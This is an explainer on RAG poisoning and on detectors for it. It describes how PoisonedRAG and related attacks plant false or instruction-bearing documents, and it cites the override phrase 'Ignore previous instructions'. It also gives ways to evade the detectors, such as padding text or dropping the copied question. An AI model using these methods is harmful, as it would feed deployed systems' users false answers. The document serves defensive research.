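# Detecting poisoned documents by their relations to other retrieved documents

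## How poisoned documents reach a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved from a collection when the question is asked. Developers use RAG to supply facts that are newer than the model's training data or specific to one field, and to reduce invented answers. The collection may hold Wikipedia articles, news, company files or web pages. Anyone who can add text to those sources can get it into the collection and try to steer the model's answers. A poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted so that it is retrieved for chosen questions and pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. Any other document counts as benign, even if it contains errors.

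Programs for finding poisoned documents fall into two broad kinds. Single-document detectors score each document on its own, while relational detectors compare documents with one another. Relational detection relies on the fact that attackers who want a particular false answer usually plant several documents, which tend to resemble and support one another. Attackers do this because of how retrieval works.

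### From question to answer

Most later tests of poisoning derive from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). *PoisonedRAG* includes a test question about who wrote the theme song for *Mission: Impossible*. The right answer is Lalo Schifrin.

Before anyone asks anything, the developers of a RAG system divide the collection into short passages and run each through an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vector is the text's embedding, and the network's training has shaped it so that texts with similar meaning have vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the system embeds that too, and compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is

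$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles; their lengths make no difference. (Some systems use the plain dot product, the top half of the fraction, where length does count.)

The retriever, which makes this comparison, ranks the passages by similarity to the question and keeps the top *k*, often five, as the candidate set. The system pastes these into a prompt with the question and a short instruction to answer from the passages, or to say it doesn't know if they don't contain an answer. The model then writes its reply. If one of the five is an encyclopaedia passage on Schifrin's television work, the reply will probably be right.

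No step in this chain checks whether a passage is true. A high similarity score means roughly that a passage is on the same topic as the question, so a passage that credits the wrong composer can still score highly.

### The PoisonedRAG attack

In Zou and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks a target question and a false target answer, here John Williams. Each planted document must rank among the top *k* for the question and, once in the prompt, lead the model to give the false answer. These requirements can conflict, because a bare copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The attacker therefore builds each document from two pieces, one for each requirement.

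The attacker has a language model write the piece with the false answer, giving it the question and the desired answer and asking for a passage of about 30 words that would lead to that answer. The attacker then checks the passage by having a model answer the question from it alone. If the check fails, the attacker tries again, up to 50 times, but two or three attempts were enough on average. For the example question, the passage describes Williams as "a renowned composer" and lists the *Mission: Impossible* theme among his works.

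How the attacker makes the retrieval piece depends on access to the retriever. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access and puts the question in front of the false passage, because repeating the question makes the document very similar to it. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a published embedding model. The attacker can then start from the question and swap words to raise the similarity score. The result can be gibberish, and the white-box document for the example opens with "if easier wrote mission discussed song". The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model that answers in either version.

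Poisoned documents work best when they contain both the question and a false passage. On Natural Questions, a benchmark with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, planting only the question produced the target answer 3% of the time. Planting only the false passage produced it 69% of the time, because only about half of the planted copies reached the top five results. Planting both together produced it 97% of the time.

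That last figure comes from the now-standard test, in which the attacker plants five documents for each of 100 target questions and the system retrieves five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and 91% from MS-MARCO, whose collection comes from the web. Although the attacker planted only five documents per question in a collection of 2.7 million, 96% of the passages retrieved on Natural Questions were planted, so the model was usually reading only poisoned documents. Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, 0.3% brought up a planted document in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed, so an operator spot-checking the system with such questions would not have noticed the attack.

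PoisonedRAG documents make false claims. An attacker can instead plant an instruction telling the model to output "John Williams" whenever it is asked the question. Security researchers call this prompt injection, although *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for PoisonedRAG. The distinction matters for detection because a command to a language model looks out of place in an encyclopaedia, while a false sentence about a composer does not.

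It is unclear whether planted instructions or false claims work better. Zou and colleagues measured 62% success for planted instructions on Natural Questions, well below their own false-claim attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the reverse with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, where instructions succeeded 94% of the time and black-box false claims 62%. The planted instructions reached the top five results more reliably in the second experiment, which probably explains part of the reversal.

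Later attacks have a wider range of aims. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues covers 13 attacks, some of which try to make the system refuse to answer, either for chosen questions or whenever a trigger word appears. Jin and colleagues also test GASLITEing, which places each planted passage close to many questions at once. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one document per question, so a relational detector has no group of planted documents to find.

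### Why attackers plant several documents

Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. The black-box attack on Natural Questions succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

As the number of poisoned documents rises, they displace benign ones and also repeat each other's claim, which creates the appearance of agreement between sources. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because with only five places, every added poisoned document removes a benign one. Retrieving more passages leaves more room for benign documents. When Zou and colleagues raised *k* to 50, poisoned documents made up only about a tenth of what the model read, but the black-box attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41% of the time, so displacement can't fully explain the attack's success.

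The content of the other passages seems to matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues added passages with the correct answer to the Natural Questions collection. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of added passages, and to 3% with a large number. They also found that most questions retrieve only one correct passage from the original collection, even without an attack. The high success rates on the standard test are therefore partly due to a shortage of correct passages, and a collection in which many sources state the same fact is already harder to poison.

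An attacker who plants several documents is easier to detect because the documents look alike. In the black-box attack, all five open with the same question and lead to the same false answer. The idea of detecting unusual groups is older than RAG. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey of methods for finding unusual data, separate point anomalies from collective anomalies. A point anomaly is a single item that differs from the rest of the data, such as a card payment far above the owner's normal spending. A collective anomaly is a group of related items that is unusual as a group, although each item may look normal by itself. Their example is a heart trace that stays at a low value for too long, which points to a fault in the rhythm even though the low value itself is normal.

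A poisoned document can be anomalous on its own or only as part of a group. Gibberish from a white-box attack may stand out on its own. A black-box passage about Williams could pass for clumsy trivia and is suspicious only alongside four more like it. Chandola and colleagues note that collective anomalies can occur only where the items are related, so a detector needs some record of the relations. The order of the readings provides this record in a heart trace, but for documents it has to be computed, usually as a graph of similarities.

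Honest documents also form groups. Five film sites that all credit Schifrin, perhaps after copying one another, are close in meaning and agree on the answer. A relational detector therefore needs a further assumption about how planted agreement differs from agreement among honest documents.

### Counting the errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign documents that it flags or removes, and its false negative rate is the share of poisoned documents that it misses. Because poisoned documents are rare in a large collection, even a small false positive rate can mean losing many benign documents. The standard test adds 500 poisoned documents to the 2.68 million documents in Natural Questions. A detector that caught all 500 with a false positive rate of 1% would also remove about 26,800 benign documents, so roughly 98% of the documents it removed would be benign.

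The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Users care about this figure, but it measures the whole system, including the model that writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues ran the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions against ten answering models without any defence. It succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-4o and 76% with a Gemini model. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on the same benchmark, with 40% for GPT-4o and 80% for the older Llama-2-13B.

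Attack success also depends on the kind of question. Jin and colleagues found that on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, 99.2% of the retrieved documents were poisoned, but the undefended attack succeeded only 28% of the time. On HotpotQA, with nearly the same share of poisoned documents, it succeeded 97% of the time. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when a detector misses almost every poisoned document. Crediting the detector requires knowing the undefended rate for the same model and questions, and preferably the detector's two error rates.

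Many experiments count an attack as successful whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the reply, which adds some noise to the measured success rates. Zou and colleagues describe a reply that credited Williams with *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. Automatic scoring counted this as a success. When people judged the replies instead, the black-box success rate with GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%.

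### Two places for a detector

A detector can clean the whole collection before use or filter the candidate set after each question. Jin and colleagues clean the collection once, in advance, which adds nothing to the time a user waits. They timed two filters that run after retrieval at 19.9 and 162.9 seconds per question, compared with 8.4 seconds for ordinary retrieval. Jiao and colleagues, who filter the candidate set, argue that checking every document beforehand is impractical because many collections are huge or change constantly. Their filter needs no extra calls to a language model, so filtering after retrieval need not be slow.

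Mistakenly deleting a benign document from the collection also does wider harm than dropping it from a candidate set, because the deletion affects every future question rather than a single answer. However, a candidate set is small and can lose only a few documents.

In a whole collection, most pairs of documents have little to do with each other, so a tight group stands out to a relational detector. Documents in a candidate set already resemble one another, because the retriever chose them all for their closeness to one question. Chandola and colleagues point out that methods working without labelled examples assume that normal items far outnumber anomalies, and raise many false alarms when that is untrue. In the full collection of the standard test, clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by a factor of several thousand, but the assumption fails in a candidate set of five, where nearly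 all the documents are poisoned. Widening retrieval to ten, as Jiao and colleagues do, can still leave half the set poisoned, and a detector that keeps the largest group of agreeing documents could then keep the attacker's.

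## Detectors that judge each document alone

A single-document detector classifies each document the same way whatever else the retriever returned, so it can reject every retrieved document. But it has to find some trace of the attack within one text. Developers have looked for unnatural wording, wording that fits the question too closely, instructions addressed to a language model, and embeddings far from those of clean documents.

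### Perplexity

The simplest filter measures how hard a text is to predict. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as if each token had been picked at random from 20 equally likely options. The filter removes every document whose perplexity is above a threshold, which developers usually set so that few known clean documents exceed it.

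Perplexity filters work well on gibberish. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved white-box PoisonedRAG documents on each of three collections. It did much worse against Adversarial Decoding, an attack that uses a language model to propose words and keeps the ones that read naturally. The filter removed 55% of those poisoned documents on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA and only 21% on MS-MARCO. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) also reports that perplexity catches word-swapping attacks but fails on readable ones.

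Black-box PoisonedRAG passages are readable from the start, since a language model wrote them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a filter based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the passages that Zou and colleagues had released for Natural Questions. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean documents. The filter removed 0.5% of the benign documents and none of the poisoned ones. Loosening the threshold until it removed 5% of benign documents would have caught only 19% of the poisoned passages. (The test was small, with 40 questions and a collection of about 24,000 documents.)

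The same filter missed only 6.2% of poisoned passages in a medical collection. Kumar and Sahaym had generated those passages themselves from a template, and they attributed the difference to the template's wording, which was harder for GPT-2 to predict than the original attackers' text. Good results on passages that researchers generate themselves may therefore be a poor guide to how well a filter detects other people's.

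Perplexity is also an average, so an attacker can lower it by adding predictable text. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical passages with sentences from clean documents, the share the detector missed rose from 6.2% to 36.1%. When they scrambled the word order of the added sentences, the share fell to zero, because scrambled text is hard to predict.

In a large collection, a perplexity threshold low enough to catch fluent poisoned documents also removes many benign ones. In a test reported in *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026), removing 20 of 40 poisoned documents by perplexity also removed about 512,000 benign ones, a quarter of the collection.

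### Masked-token probability

Kim and colleagues avoid the dilution problem by checking only the words that got a document retrieved. Their method, GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability), relies on the fact that words chosen to raise a similarity score often fit badly into the surrounding sentence.

It starts from the similarity between the question *q* and a retrieved document *d*. For each token *t* in the document, GMTP computes

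$$g_t=\left\|\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{Sim}(E_Q(q),E_D(d))\right\|_2$$

where $e_t$ is the token's own vector, and $E_Q$ and $E_D$ are the networks that embed the question and the document. The value $g_t$ measures how strongly the similarity would respond to a small change in that token. GMTP keeps the tokens with above-average values, up to a maximum of ten.

It then hides these tokens one at a time and has BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, estimate the probability of the original token. Some of the ten will be ordinary words that simply matter to the topic, so GMTP averages only the five lowest probabilities. This average is the document's P-score. GMTP removes a document whose P-score falls below

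$$\tau=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{P-score}_i$$

The sum runs over *K* = 1,000 questions from the training data, each with a document known to be relevant, and λ is 0.1. On Natural Questions, relevant documents had P-scores of about 29%, which would put the threshold near 3%. White-box PoisonedRAG documents averaged 0.02%.

With a gap that wide, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents on all three collections, including those from Adversarial Decoding that perplexity filtering had missed. The success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions fell from 80% to 3.5%. The loss of benign documents varied. Kim and colleagues scored each system from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked relevant documents when there was no attack. In the runs for two of the three attacks, the filter lowered this score from 0.418 to 0.389 on Natural Questions, and from 0.171 to 0.114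 on MS-MARCO, a drop of a third.

All three attacks in this experiment choose words to raise a similarity score. Kim and colleagues did not test false documents written without that step, and acknowledge that GMTP may have difficulty detecting them. Black-box PoisonedRAG skips the step and the retriever still picks its documents reliably, although Kim and colleagues note that an attacker who skips it cannot be sure of retrieval. The part of each PoisonedRAG document meant to get it retrieved is an ordinary question, so BERT would probably predict its masked words easily.

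### Overlap with the question

Two filters use a copied question as a sign of poisoning, though neither looks for it directly. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents the first, RAGuard, which retrieves three times as many documents as the system needs so that enough remain after filtering. As Kumar and Sahaym describe it, RAGuard compares the perplexity of a document's two halves and checks the document's similarity to the question. A document fails if any of these measurements falls in the extreme 2.5% of the range for clean documents.

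In Kumar and Sahaym's reimplementation, RAGuard missed 19.1% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions and removed 6.5% of the benign documents. When they deleted the copied question from the front of each poisoned passage and changed nothing else, RAGuard missed 76.3%, so it had mostly been detecting the copied question. A much simpler test, checking whether a document contained the question word for word, caught every original poisoned passage with a false positive rate of 2.5%.

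An attacker can easily drop the question from a poisoned passage, but this can make the passage less likely to be retrieved. In this small collection, 93% of the shortened passages still reached the candidate set of ten, while about half reached the top five in Zou and colleagues' full-size test.

The other filter, FilterRAG, counts shared words. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have a small language model answer the question from one document at a time. For a document *d*, question *q* and resulting answer *a*, they compute

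$$\text{Freq-Density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\mathrm{Freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

FilterRAG scores each document by counting every occurrence of words that match the question or answer, including close synonyms, and dividing by the number of different words in the document. It removes documents that score 0.2 or more.

A short, direct and correct answer also scores high. For example, if a document consists only of the sentence "Lalo Schifrin wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible", all nine of its words appear in the question or the answer, so it scores 1 and FilterRAG removes it. Edemacu and colleagues say the threshold is hard to choose, and offer a second version that trains a small classifier on this measure, perplexity and two other features.

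### Classifiers for planted instructions

Several trained classifiers check any text that reaches a language model for planted instructions. PromptGuard, released by Meta, is a small network trained on examples of malicious and harmless text. DataSentinel gives a language model the document, preceded by an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to return the key, something in the document has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the document. Its developers trained this model against attacks that adapt to avoid detection.

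Jin and colleagues compared both with their relational detector, CleanBase, using nine attacks on six collections. Five of the attacks plant documents containing explicit instructions, and PromptGuard missed at most 0.1% of these documents on average. But it missed 35.6% of the black-box PoisonedRAG documents and flagged 27.9% of all benign documents.

These averages hide very large differences between collections:

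| Collection | Benign documents flagged by PromptGuard | Black-box PoisonedRAG documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.5% | 0.0% |
| FEVER | 36.4% | 30.8% |
| Natural Questions | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| FiQA (finance) | 31.1% | 22.0% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 6.2% | 99.8% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.3% | 57.2% |

PromptGuard caught every poisoned document on HotpotQA but also flagged more than half of the benign ones. On ArguAna it flagged a larger share of the benign documents than of the poisoned ones, which is worse than flagging at random. The exception was SciFact, where it caught 43% of the poisoned documents with hardly any false alarms. PromptGuard may be reacting to the question at the front of each document, but Jin and colleagues did not test this.

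On Natural Questions, a false positive rate of 35.9% means deleting about 960,000 legitimate documents. Filtering reduced the black-box attack's success rate from 88% to 5%, but it also made retrieval worse for ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one relevant document fell from 81% to 65%.

DataSentinel has the opposite problem. Its false positive rate averaged 0.4%, although Jin and colleagues estimated the rate for the three largest collections from samples of 5,000 documents, because DataSentinel was too slow to run on millions. It missed 98.4% of the black-box PoisonedRAG documents and lowered the attack's average success rate only from 52.7% to 52.0%, as one would expect, because a false sentence about a composer doesn't stop the model from repeating the key.

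DataSentinel also missed 69.8% of the plainest planted instructions, but only 30.6% when the attacker put "Ignore previous instructions" in front of the same text.

Words like these also cause false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, describe earlier work in which classifiers flagged harmless prompts because they contained "ignore" or "system". In their own comparison, no classifier was best on every test set, and results depended heavily on the threshold. They tested prompts rather than retrieved documents, but a collection with software manuals or computer security articles would contain many such words.

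### Distance from clean documents

A detector can also use a document's embedding instead of its wording. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version for medical question answering. The defender collects clean documents for the questions that need protection and measures how far each new document's embedding is from theirs.

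Ordinary distance is a poor guide, because embeddings vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Xian and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step in a direction of low variation as longer. For a document with embedding *x*, the squared distance is

$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma_\beta^{-1}\,(x-\mu),\qquad \Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)S+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

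Here μ is the average embedding of the reference set, *S* is its covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings vary, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The second term in $\Sigma_\beta$ adds a little variation in every direction. Without it, the matrix may not be reliably invertible when the reference set is small. The detector flags any document whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of the reference set, so it should flag roughly 5% of similar clean documents.

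This method counts as single-document detection even though it uses other documents, because that reference set is fixed in advance. A poisoned document gets the same score whether it is retrieved alone or with four near-copies.

The method works when poisoned documents lie closer to the question than honest ones do. Xian and colleagues found that clean documents retrieved by Contriever, a widely used embedding model, were at an angle of about 70 degrees to the question. Their own poisoned documents, which consisted of the question followed by unrelated text, were much closer to the question. They reported near-perfect detection in almost all of their tests, and in a further test they removed more than 95% of PoisonedRAG documents.

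Later results are much weaker. Kumar and Sahaym tested DRS, a related detector that looks for shifts in directions where clean embeddings hardly vary. On Natural Questions, it missed 85.4% of the poisoned passages and removed 15.4% of the benign documents. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) presents an attack designed to keep its text fluent. Mahalanobis scoring and a simplified RAGuard each caught about a third of the attack's poisoned documents.

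DRS can block many benign documents when its reference set is too small. In an earlier version of their test, Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS on 199 clean documents with 384-dimensional embeddings. That was too few documents to estimate the variation in every direction, and DRS blocked 94.5% of the benign medical documents. With a large enough set, it blocked 3.5%. Xian and colleagues' approach also requires the defender to know which questions an attacker will target, or at least to have clean documents for all the plausible ones. That may be realistic for a hospital with a narrow set of questions, but much less so for a general search assistant.

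### Why one document may not be enough

There is a formal limit on all of these methods. Suppose that a detector measures some features of a document, such as its perplexity or its embedding, and combines them into a score *s*. It flags the document if the score exceeds a threshold *t*. Let $P_B$ be the distribution of those features among benign documents and $P_A$ their distribution among poisoned ones. If $P_A=P_B$, then for every possible score and threshold

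$$\Pr_{A}[s>t]=\Pr_{B}[s>t]$$

If poisoned and benign documents have the same distribution of features, a detector that judges each document alone by those features catches the same share of poisoned documents as it wrongly removes of benign ones. A detector that removes 1% of the benign documents catches 1% of the poisoned ones, and a better formula or longer training on the same features can't improve on this. If the two distributions differ slightly, the detector can gain a slight advantage. The gap between the share of poisoned documents caught and the false positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of feature values.

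$P_A$ and $P_B$ are marginal distributions, which describe documents one at a time. The joint distribution describes several documents together, and it can differ between two groups even when their marginal distributions are identical.

Suppose benign documents are sorted by perplexity into 100 bands, each with the same number of documents. An attacker picks one band at random and writes five similar passages that fall into it. Taken alone, each poisoned passage is as likely as a benign document to fall into any given band. A filter that removes the top band will therefore remove 1% of the benign documents and, averaged over many attacks, 1% of the poisoned ones.

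Perplexity, which was useless for single documents, can reveal poisoning when the five passages are compared with one another. Poisoned passages always share a perplexity band, so a rule that flags any three documents in the same band would catch every poisoned group. If benign documents fall into bands independently, the rule would also falsely flag about 0.1% of benign sets of five.

The example depends on benign documents being spread out. If the five benign documents instead came from one encyclopaedia with a uniform style and fell into only three bands, the chance that at least three shared a band would be 63%, and the rule would be nearly worthless. The joint distribution helps only if benign documents resemble one another less than planted ones do.

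Kumar and Sahaym found that a random poisoned passage from Natural Questions had higher perplexity than a random benign document about 77% of the time. A perplexity filter still caught none of the poisoned passages, because a threshold that spares 99% of clean documents is far above the range where the two groups differ. On the same candidate sets, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, which look for clusters of similar documents, missed 0% and 4.5% of the poisoned passages, with false positive rates of 14.9% and 2.5%, respectively. A filter that compares documents for contradictions missed 93.5%.

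Unlike a benign passage, a poisoned passage about John Williams is false, so a detector that could check the claim would not need other planted documents to catch it. The formal limit doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the features that a detector measures. But where the model lacks the fact in question, the detector would need its own trustworthy source.

### Documents without companions

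CleanBase flags only groups of at least three similar documents, so it cannot catch a lone poisoned document. PromptGuard will almost certainly flag that document if it contains a visible instruction, but it also raises false alarms.

Single-document detectors also have an advantage with gibberish. In a white-box attack, the attacker optimises each document towards the question separately, so the documents can differ considerably. CleanBase missed 72.6% of them on Natural Questions. In a separate test by Kim and colleagues on the same collection, a perplexity filter removed 99.6% of those retrieved.

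The hardest case for both approaches is a lone document that states a falsehood in ordinary prose. CorruptRAG comes close to this by planting one document per question and presenting the false answer as a correction that the latest data confirms, which is also how an honest correction might read. The published version still copies the target question, so a simple text search can find the document. An attacker who can get the document retrieved without copying the question would remove that clue.

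## Turning documents into a graph

A similarity graph has one node per document, and each edge is weighted by how similar its two documents are. A similarity matrix holds the same weights in a table with one row and one column per document. Building the graph requires choosing which documents to include, what the edge weights measure and which edges to keep.

### Which documents become nodes

CleanBase cleans the collection in advance, so it gives every document a node. The 2.68 million documents of Natural Questions form about 3.6 trillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Filters that run after retrieval compare far fewer documents. GuardRAG (Jiao and colleagues) and *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) both retrieve ten documents per question, which form only 45 pairs.

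A graph of the candidate set contains only the poisoned documents that the retriever found. If an attacker plants five documents and two reach the candidate set, the detector has to find a pair instead of a group of five. A graph of the whole collection contains all five, regardless of the query.

Anyone building the graph must also decide how to handle near-duplicates. GuardRAG drops any retrieved document whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked one is at least 0.98, so that a page copied by several websites doesn't look like a coordinated group. Zheng and colleagues reason that a clustering step could also merge an attacker's near-copies, so they plant only one poisoned document per question in their main experiments. Those experiments test whether a graph can isolate a single poisoned document, whereas CleanBase needs a group of them.

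### What an edge measures

The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. GuardRAG uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead, after scaling every embedding to length 1. The two are then interchangeable, because

$$\|a-b\|^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$$

Jiao and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.877 between documents retrieved from clean collections, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.62.

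A high edge weight is weak evidence that two documents agree, since a passage crediting Schifrin and one crediting Williams share a topic.

Edges can also measure shared words. BM25, a formula from keyword search, scores a text by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and each repetition less. To compare two documents, Zheng and colleagues use each in turn as the query and average the scores:

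$$w_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{BM25}(i,j)+\mathrm{BM25}(j,i)\right)$$

BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so a threshold chosen for cosine similarity can't be reused for them. RAGDefender, introduced in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), compares pairs of passages by their embeddings and, for simple factual questions, also uses shared keywords to help estimate how many passages are poisoned.

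Two documents may look alike only because both echo the question. In another version of GRADA, the edge weight includes a penalty for this:

$$w_{ij}=\max\left(\mathrm{sim}(i,j)-\alpha\left[\mathrm{sim}(i,q)+\mathrm{sim}(j,q)\right],\,0\right)$$

Here *q* is the question and α, which Zheng and colleagues set to 0.4, controls the strength of the penalty. Two documents keep the edge between them only if they are more similar to each other than their similarity to the question would explain.

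Comparing the answers that documents lead to is a more direct approach. ReliabilityRAG, as Jin and colleagues describe it, has a language model answer the question from each document separately and then checks whether the answers are consistent. This separates the Schifrin and Williams passages easily, but it takes an extra model call for every document. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) checks pairs of documents for contradictions, so its links represent contradictions instead of similarity.

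### Three blocks of the matrix

Researchers who planted the poisoned documents themselves can sort the similarity matrix into three blocks. One holds the similarities between benign documents, another those between poisoned documents, and the third holds the cross-class edges, which join a poisoned document to a benign one. (A detector can't sort the matrix like this, since it doesn't know which documents are poisoned.)

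Suppose that a question retrieves five benign documents and three poisoned ones, with these cosine similarities:

| | To a benign document | To a poisoned document | To the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each benign document | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Each poisoned document | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The eight documents form 28 pairs, of which ten contain two benign documents, three contain two poisoned documents, and 15 are cross-class. The poisoned documents are very similar to one another, and they are less similar to the benign documents than the benign documents are to one another.

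Despite these abnormalities, the poisoned documents are not outliers in the ordinary sense. *Trustworthy RAG* also measures how far each document's embedding lies from the average of the retrieved batch. In the example, each poisoned document has a cosine similarity of 0.79 to the average, and each benign document has 0.75. The benign documents are slightly farther from the average because the three poisoned embeddings point in nearly the same direction and shift the average towards themselves.

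### Which edges to keep

With only a few documents, a detector can keep every edge and use the weights to distinguish strong connections from weak ones, as GRADA does. In the example, this keeps all 15 cross-class edges.

A second option is to join each document only to its *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* documents most similar to it. Jin and colleagues tried two versions. The looser one, which CleanBase uses by default with *k* = 10, joins two documents if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. The stricter one joins them only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours.

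In the example, the two rules give different graphs when *k* is 3. Each poisoned document has only two other poisoned documents as possible neighbours, so its third neighbour has to be benign, at a similarity of 0.40. The poisoned document is not among that benign document's three nearest neighbours, because the benign document has four benign neighbours at 0.60. Only the looser rule therefore creates a cross-class edge. If *k* is 2, neither rule does.

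CleanBase links each document to its nearest neighbours and removes edges below a similarity threshold. The threshold matters because every document has nearest neighbours, however dissimilar they are. Without it, CleanBase wrongly flagged 99.5% of the benign documents in Jin and colleagues' test on Natural Questions.

The threshold determines which groups remain in the graph. CleanBase looks for cliques, sets of at least three nodes in which every pair has an edge. With a threshold of 0.5, the example contains a benign clique of five and a poisoned clique of three. At 0.7 only the poisoned clique remains, and at 0.95 there are no edges. GuardRAG instead sets a cutoff for each question from the distances it finds.

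A threshold without the neighbour step also fails in a large collection. Jin and colleagues tried a threshold six standard deviations above the average similarity of randomly chosen documents. Of the 3.6 trillion pairs, 2.34 billion passed, whereas only about 3,500 would have if similarities followed a bell curve. Documents had more than 1,700 neighbours each on average, which made the search for cliques impractical. Wikipedia evidently contains a large number of closely related benign passages, many of them probably from the same article or from articles written to the same pattern.

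RAGDefender instead keeps a fixed number of edges. It estimates how many documents are poisoned, calculates how many pairs that many documents could form, and keeps that number of the most similar pairs. If it correctly estimates three in the example, it keeps exactly the three poisoned pairs. If it estimates four, it keeps six pairs, and the other three come from the benign block.

### Poisoned documents that are too similar

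CleanBase, GuardRAG and RAGDefender all look for a block of poisoned documents that are unusually similar to each other. On MS-MARCO, Kim, Lee and Koo measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between benign ones. Jin and colleagues found a similar separation on Natural Questions, but they compared poisoned pairs with randomly selected benign pairs. Those are easy to tell apart, since two random Wikipedia passages rarely share a subject. False alarms come from closely related benign pairs, of which there are billions.

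Jiao and colleagues made a harder comparison, using only documents retrieved for the same question. They examined 100 questions from each of three collections under three attacks, for a total of 900 cases. In 896 cases, the poisoned documents were closer on average to one another than to the benign documents. In 862, GuardRAG's clustering step put all the retrieved poisoned documents in a single cluster. All four exceptions to the first result came from white-box PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, and 28 of the 38 exceptions to the second were also on MS-MARCO.

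The figure of 896 is less decisive than it looks. Any close group of documents, honest or not, is closer to itself than to everything else. It matters more whether the poisoned documents are closer to one another than the benign documents are, and on average they were, in all three collections:

| Attack and collection | Distance between poisoned documents | Distance between benign documents | Cross-class distance |
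|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Black-box, HotpotQA | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Black-box, MS-MARCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| White-box, Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| White-box, HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| White-box, MS-MARCO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The third attack, PoisonCraft, builds its documents from a fixed template, and these were even closer together, at distances of 0.22 to 0.26. White-box PoisonedRAG documents were the most spread out, which is consistent with CleanBase's difficulty in detecting them.

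The size of the gap depends heavily on the setting. A distance of 0.68 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.77, far higher than the 0.309 that Kim, Lee and Koo measured for benign MS-MARCO documents. The two teams used different embedding models and probably different selections of benign documents. A threshold of 0.7 that separates the two groups in one setting would join most of them in the other.

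### Poisoned documents that are too different from the rest

GRADA instead relies on the similarity between poisoned and genuine documents. Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers make their documents resemble the question but don't try to make them resemble the other retrieved documents. They report an average similarity of 0.82 among genuine documents and about 0.35 between poisoned and genuine ones, but they don't name the collection or the similarity measure. GRADA's ranking step counts similarity to other documents as support, so a document that resembles few others ranks low. It therefore favors tightly connected groups, which CleanBase treats as suspicious.

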